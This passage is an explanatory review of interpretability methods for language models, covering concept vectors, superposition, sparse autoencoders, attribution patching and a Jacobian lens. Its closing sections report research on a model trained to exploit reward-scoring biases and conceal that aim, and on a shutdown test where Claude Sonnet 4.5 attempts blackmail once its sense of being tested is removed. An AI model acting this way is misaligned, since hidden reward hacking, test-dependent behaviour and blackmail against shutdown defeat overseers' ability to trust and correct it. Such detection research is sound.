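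| Class of concept | Marker that opens the header of the model's turn | Marker that closes the header | Token chosen separately for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Fondness for places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

Beaglehole and colleagues recorded from the closing marker. Their results would suggest that Llama-3.1-8B has directions for nearly all moods but hardly any fears. Recording two tokens earlier reverses that conclusion for fears. The choice of token had similar effects on four other methods of finding the vector, including the difference of means, so the problem is not specific to recursive feature machines.

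Choosing one of four candidate tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² combinations, too many to try. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead use the model's attention to choose the tokens. Prompts with the concept begin with an extra instruction, such as to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they pick the token that attends most to this instruction, because they assume the concept will be most active there.

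They also trained the predictor on how strongly the token attends to the instruction, instead of on a 1 or 0, because the instruction may affect some prompts more than others. And they steered only the layers where attention to the instruction was higher than chance would explain. With all three changes, about 95 percent of the concepts were steerable. So roughly half of the concepts had looked absent only because of how the researchers had searched for them.

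The success rates also don't show how much results vary between prompts. The same vector can work for one prompt, fail for another, and occasionally push the output the opposite way. The best value of ε also differs between concepts. Vectors from differently worded instructions can point in clearly different directions and still steer about equally well, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as the model's own direction for the concept. The same is true of the nearly perpendicular CAVs that Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

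### More properties than dimensions

All of these vectors require a person to name a concept first. Even 512 named concepts don't help detect a shortcut that nobody has thought of, which is how TCAV failed in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The alternative is to use software to search the activations for recurring directions and to name them afterwards.

A single neuron in a model's multi-layer perceptrons can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This makes it difficult to identify concepts with individual neurons, although they are an obvious place to start because each has its own activation.

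The leading explanation has been superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines it as a model representing more features than its activations have dimensions, where a feature is a property that has a direction of its own. A layer with two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

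If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectifier sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The output still shows which features are present, but each appears at half its strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel, the activations are (0, 0) and the features cannot be recovered.

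Superposition therefore works when few features are present at a time. This is plausible for text, since a sentence about the Titanic does not usually also concern DNA, Python and marriage. Superposition works much better in high-dimensional spaces than in this example, because they have room for very many nearly perpendicular directions.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. The post describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so each looks polysemantic, but the layer has as many dimensions as features, and a rotation would separate them. The other two ways are representing a feature by something other than a direction, such as a curve, and building a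 representation without separate features.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the common design with rectifiers, which turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers and then back again:

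f(x) = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. The columns together form the dictionary. Training chooses the weights to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where the columns of W_d have length 1. The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction of x. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. A newer design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations for each input.

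This objective has no term for what features mean to people or for the model's output. Researchers hope that using few features at a time will produce meaningful ones, but the penalty can work against that. Suppose "dog" and "curly" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a poodle's activations are their sum. Using both features incurs a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. A single "poodle" feature along the diagonal needs an activation of only √2, so its penalty is 1.41λ, and it reconstructs the activations just as well. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by adding "poodle" and leaving "dog" inactive for poodles. A user who monitors the "dog" feature will see it respond to most dogs and may not notice the exception.

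The penalty also makes every active feature a little too weak. If a single feature should have the value s, training minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2. A feature that should have a value below λ/2 is set to zero. Rare concepts are at a further disadvantage because a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, however important it is when it occurs.

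*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models, and researchers have since trained dictionaries with more than a hundred thousand features. Retraining an autoencoder can produce a different dictionary, which suggests that a dictionary is not a unique list of the model's concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Just 30 percent of the features, roughly 39,000, were shared. They saw the same effect in several layers of three language models. The older design, which uses a sparsity penalty, was more stable than TopK, even at the same level of sparsity.

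Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. So when someone searches for an unknown shortcut, not finding it in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because a second dictionary might contain it.

### Labels, and a network that has learned nothing

The entries in a learned dictionary are directions, or features, that come without labels. To label 131,000 of them, researchers give another language model the passages in which each feature was most active, and the model writes a short description, such as "mentions of ships". They then score the description by giving it to a model with new passages and having the model predict where the feature will be active. The score is higher when the predictions closely match the actual activations.

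*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) put this procedure through the test that guided backpropagation had failed on image classifiers. It trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, these autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as autoencoders for trained transformers did, and their features got similar description scores.

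A transformer with random weights still assigns a different vector to each token, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "the" or to "ship". The description "the word 'ship'" is accurate and scores highly, but the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Rahbar had found the same with probes on brain scans.

The scores therefore correctly describe when a feature is active, but they do not show that the feature is abstract or that the model's computation depends on it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics* recommends routinely running the same analysis on a randomised network as a control, and separately measuring how abstract the features are.

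### Dictionaries against simple baselines

Another test of a dictionary is whether it does a useful task better than a simpler tool. AxBench, a benchmark introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2025, compared many methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Google language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, simple methods that use activations, such as the difference of means, did best. For steering, writing the concept into the prompt beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

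AxBench scores a steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. It combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. This penalises a common failure of strong steering, which is to put the concept in every sentence and ruin the rest of the answer. AxBench also compares steering with prompting, which is a high bar because modern language models are trained to follow prompts. The comparison is fair if the goal is only to get a certain kind of answer, but prompting does not help explain what a direction inside the model does. The success of prompting on AxBench does not contradict the C++ result from Beaglehole and colleagues, since a method can perform worse on average and still perform better on particular tasks.

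*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested detection more thoroughly, on over a hundred datasets with yes-or-no labels. The autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so they cannot contain information that the activations lack. They could still make a concept easier to find when there are so few examples that a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, as with CAVs. If the dictionary already has a feature for French text, building a French detector only requires selecting that feature.

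Kantamneni and colleagues therefore focused on conditions where this advantage should matter: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder probes won on some datasets, but some wins are expected in any such comparison, and a user has to choose a method before seeing the test results. The researchers compared a toolbox of ordinary probes with the same toolbox plus autoencoder probes, using the training data to choose a probe each time. Adding the autoencoder probes gave no consistent improvement.

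They also looked at tasks for which dictionaries seemed particularly promising, such as finding misleading correlations and mislabelled data. The autoencoders helped, but simple methods without them achieved similar results.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut AxBench's findings on steering, arguing that it underrated autoencoders because of how it selected and labelled features. A label that describes when a feature is active may not describe what happens when someone increases its activation. For example, a feature that is active on the word "ship" might mainly make the model write "captain" next. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, autoencoders came close to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that AxBench uses as a reference. Very high sparsity also seemed less important for steering than earlier work had suggested.

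This suggests that the dictionaries contain useful directions that the automatic labels had misdescribed. But supervision requires someone to name the concept and supply examples of it in advance, and dictionaries were meant to remove that requirement. Jørgensen and Hansen partly answer this objection by showing that features selected using only the interpretability-based components of their procedure also tended to cause what their labels described. However, their strongest comparison with LoRA uses the full supervised version.

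### Are the neurons legible after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes the reason for training dictionaries. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have one understandable function and that researchers wrongly attributed the apparent tangle to superposition. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons without needing a second network to translate them.

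The diagnosis had been widely influential. In a July 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, one writer recalled that a year earlier superposition had seemed the most important open problem in the field. Cammarata had helped establish this view. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would recover the car signal from those neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this form.

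His main experiment concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron had been interpretable. He retrained the network with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. By his count, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons of smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition predicts.

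Cammarata estimates that far more neurons in language models can be understood than earlier work found. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated project that he started at OpenAI the same year could explain about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2, or some 5,200 of 307,000. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. In Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, with details to follow in a companion paper.

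He thinks many of the neurons that still seem to have several unrelated functions developed them gradually during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The mixture looks odd in the finished neuron but makes sense given its history. Other cases were measurement errors. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the software looked only at earlier words, but the neuron often responded when "boat" was about to come next.

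The image experiment is the more convincing evidence because it changes the architecture while holding size and data fixed. The tangle should have remained if a lack of neurons had caused it. The experiment does not show that language models became tangled for the same reason, or that they are now untangled. The estimates for language models come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. An auditor who accepts any sensible connection will find fewer unexplained neurons than one who requires a description that predicts the activations on new text. The finding about random transformers also applies here, since a neuron can have a clear description without having learned anything.

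*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same classifier, found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set of angles covered by individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. But finding an extra feature in a dictionary does not prove that the network uses it. A curve at an angle between those of two neurons will activate both, and an autoencoder may give that combination its own entry even if later layers use the two neurons separately. To test whether the network uses the combination itself, researchers would have to change it without changing what each neuron contributes separately, and see whether the later layers respond.

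Superposition would remain in a transformer's token vectors even if every neuron had a single, legible function. In the standard design that Davarmanesh and colleagues describe, each layer has four times as many neurons as a token's vector has numbers, and each neuron adds its output to that vector along its own direction. A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a single layer would contribute 16,384, so the contributions must overlap. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, researchers would still need a way to separate these contributions in the token's vector, where they usually look for concept vectors.

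## Gradients taken over concepts in large language models

A concept vector or learned feature describes one place in a language model's computation. It does not show which earlier features produced it or how much the output depends on it. For image classifiers, TCAV estimated this dependence by taking the dot product of a gradient and a concept's direction. Much current work on language models extends this method by using gradients to estimate how strongly one component or learned feature affects another or the output.

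### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. A researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They run the model on the first prompt, but replace the activation of one attention head or neuron with its activation from the second. The component's effect is the resulting change in the log-probability of "Spain".

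Every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, an older model from DeepMind, because a researcher can swap each neuron separately at every token. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · ∂F/∂a

where F is the output measure and a is the component's activation on the first prompt. Two forward passes supply all the old and new activations, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. The formula resembles conceptual sensitivity, but the direction comes from the difference between two prompts instead of a set of concept examples, and the size of the difference counts.

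Suppose a model has two components, and the output is F = 2a + ab. The first prompt gives a = 1 and b = 2, so F is 4. The second gives a = 3 and b = 1.

| Component | Change in activation | Gradient | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 + b = 4 | 8 | 8 |
| b | −1 | a = 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both estimates are exact because F is linear in each component when the other is held fixed. But swapping both components raises F from 4 to 9, a change of 5, while their separate effects add up to 7. Attribution patching scores components one at a time, so even exact scores do not give the effect of swapping a group.

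### Saturation and cancellation

Attention often breaks the straight-line assumption. An attention head turns its scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. When only one score s changes, its weight follows the curve σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is nearly flat once the weight is close to 1.

Let F = a + 10σ(s), and suppose a rises from 1 to 3 while s falls from 6 to 0. Swapping in the new value of a alone changes F by 2, and swapping in the new value of s alone changes it by −4.98. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a correctly, but it estimates the effect of s as only −0.15 because σ is nearly flat at 6. It therefore ranks s below a, even though s has the larger effect.

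AtP*, the improved version by Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the example, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. Multiplying that change by the gradient with respect to the weight, which is 10, gives the correct −4.98. Doing this for every query and key, the vectors from which heads compute their scores, takes less computation than two forward passes.

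Gradient estimates can also be wrong when a component affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through a later layer is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

To catch such cases, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. It then combines the absolute estimates:

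combined estimate = (sum of the L absolute estimates) / (L − 1)

In a model with ten layers, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The ten results sum to 1.08, and dividing by 9 gives a combined estimate of 0.12, close to the true 0.10.

Both changes target components that the estimate misses. Kramár and colleagues worry less about components it wrongly ranks high, because a researcher can check the top of the list with real swaps. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the largest effects with less computation than the alternatives, which included swapping random groups of components. AtP* improved on it. For attention components on the city prompts, most of the improvement came from recomputing the weights. Blocking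 layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They swap random subsets of the components and compare the results for subsets that contain a given component with the results for those that do not. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effects of components outside the top of the list. The limit relies on effects within a group roughly adding up, which they did not in the two-component example.

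### Corrections since AtP*

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the network downstream of the component. They extend the estimate by one term:

actual effect = ∇F · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in activation and H is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. The curvature of the whole downstream network differed from that of the component's own activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the local curvature to correct the estimate produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang present this as the reason earlier fixes such as AtP* fall short, but they left AtP* out of their main comparison because it scores smaller units.

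One correction step may not be enough. In the attention example, the second-order term improves the estimate for s only from −0.15 to −0.59, because the curve hardly bends at 6 either. Splitting the change into five equal steps, and computing the slope and curvature anew at each, gives −4.88. These are the errors Zhang and Wang measured for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

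| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". Five steps worked well on this task for GPT-2 and Llama, but a single step made the error much worse for Pythia. On factual prompts, the correction hardly helped. Enough steps should remove the error, as with integrated gradients, so either five were far too few for these prompts or something other than curvature contributed to it.

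An error of this kind can change which parts of a model a researcher studies. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task. Attribution patching understated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. One correction step moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate to flag unreliable scores. On Pythia 410M, their recommended threshold caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The flag requires the second-order term, so using it saves little computation over a one-step correction. It is more useful for deciding which components need several steps.

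A correction that takes less computation relies on errors that components share. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that on a single prompt many estimates are wrong in the same direction. They perform actual swaps on a small, representative sample of neurons, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining swaps on the neurons with the largest estimates.

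With 256 real swaps per layer, the correction lowered the average error on Gemma 2 9B by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where the swaps covered about 1 percent of the neurons, the reduction was 14 to 18 percent. Both approaches identified the ten largest effects on Gemma almost perfectly, so the correction mainly helps someone who needs accurate effect sizes for all the neurons.

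The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of neurons they had picked because their estimates were large, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were also unreliable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual prompts, but increased it by 52 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task.

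### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons are parts of an architecture, and a list of the important ones does not explain what they represent. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which use learned features as units instead. The researchers train a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce what the multi-layer perceptrons compute using only a few active features at a time. They then substitute the transcoder for the perceptrons to get a replacement model whose features a person can try to name.

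For each prompt, they fix the attention weights and the normalization factors at the values from the original model's run. Golden's detached Jacobian uses the same device. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, apart from a constant, and each earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t

link = (activation of s) × (gradient of t's input with respect to the activation of s)

Suppose the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1.5 toward "Texas", while "state" has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives links to "Texas" of 3 and 0.5. Saturation cannot distort these links, because everything between two linked features is linear once the researchers have fixed the other parts.

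The transcoder does not reproduce the perceptrons exactly, so the researchers add whatever it misses as error nodes. With these nodes, the replacement model gives the original output on that prompt. If "Texas" has a total input of 4.5 in the example, an error node might supply the remaining 1. The graph then shows that something else contributed to "Texas" but does not identify what it was.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for "Dallas" to features for "Texas", and from these, together with features for "capital", to features that promote the answer "Austin". It also contained a more direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the route through Texas, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features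 with "California" features in the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

This check is necessary because a graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same answer differently from the original model. A graph also shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to a given token, because the attention weights are fixed. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are therefore selected successes, and even in those, much of the computation is in error nodes or in small links that the researchers cut from the graph.

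### Averaging the Jacobian

An attribution graph explains one prompt. The Jacobian lens describes what an activation tends to lead to in general. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian between a token's vector h at layer ℓ and the model's final vectors at the same and later positions. They average it over positions and over a thousand short texts:

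J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

The result is one square table per layer. To read an activation h, the software multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalizes the result and applies the table W that the model itself uses to turn final vectors into logits:

scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h)

The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Each row of W · J_ℓ is a direction in layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. These directions serve the same purpose as CAVs, but nobody has to collect examples of each concept, because the directions are computed from gradients and named by their tokens. The backward passes require a lot of computation but run only once per model. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

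Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one text combines the activation's general effect with effects specific to that text. If the specific effects vary randomly between texts, averaging over n texts shrinks them by a factor of √n, or about 32 for a thousand texts. SmoothGrad relies on the same principle. Ten texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform two older lenses, and more texts brought modest gains.

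Averaging also cancels out influence that changes direction with the context. If an activation raises the logit of "bank" in half of all texts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the model uses it in every text.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model should compute before answering. The Jacobian lens recovered these words more often than the logit lens, which treats an interior activation as if it were the final one, but the advantage was small on two of the sets. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output, did worst and tended to show the answer instead of the unspoken word.

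### Replacing one word with another

Reading "spider" in a layer shows that the layer encodes the concept. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swap an activation's components along two lens directions. If the activation has 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they change it to 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leave everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. After the exchange it answers 6, although the prompt names neither animal. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such exchanges changed the answer to the matching one in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

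The swap might work only because the "spider" direction partly encodes "8". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the animals took effect earlier, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then computes the number of legs.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether lens directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. They computed a vector for each unspoken step from ordinary activations, much like a difference of means, and split it into a part built from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original value, the answer changed in 6 percent of trials. This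 is further evidence that the share of variance a concept explains can be a poor measure of how much the model uses it.

Exchanging one concept for another succeeds less often than the clearest examples suggest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes exchanging "France" for "China" in four questions, after which the model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange succeeded 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. It failed more often when the original word was only weakly present in the lens reading. In those cases, the model may compute with the concept in another way, or its direction for the concept may differ from its direction for the single word.

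### What a reading can miss

A word can appear in the reading even when the current task does not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and several tasks that depended on the language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the reading about equally often whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

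The lens also misses some information that the model uses. For example, the model can break lines at the right width, which requires tracking their length, while no numbers appear in the lens's reading. When the model is asked how long the line is, the numbers do appear, and swapping them changes the answer.

A more obvious limit is that each direction belongs to one token. "Prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, therefore shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to connect them. A concept spread over many tokens may not be recognisable at all. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to build directions for longer phrases but think these methods need improvement. The reading is also an unordered list, so it does not show how its concepts are related. It is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and some lists from later layers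 also make no sense to the researchers.

Within these limits, the lens addresses a weakness of TCAV, which cannot detect a shortcut unless someone has thought of it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the automatic scoring of its answers and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The logit lens did not show them, and they never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the aim and counted those two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

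They also used the lens to change Sonnet 4.5's behavior in a staged test, in which the model learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens output while the model read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words, the share of responses in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is good evidence that the directions affected the model's behavior, but the model still did not attempt blackmail in most cases, so its suspicion of a test was not the only thing preventing it.

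These success rates come from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic invited commentaries from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability, and released code for the lens. It also worked with the website Neuronpedia on a demonstration that lets outsiders see whether the readings make sense in models with public weights. An independent replication would also have to repeat the exchanges in those models and count how often the answers change.
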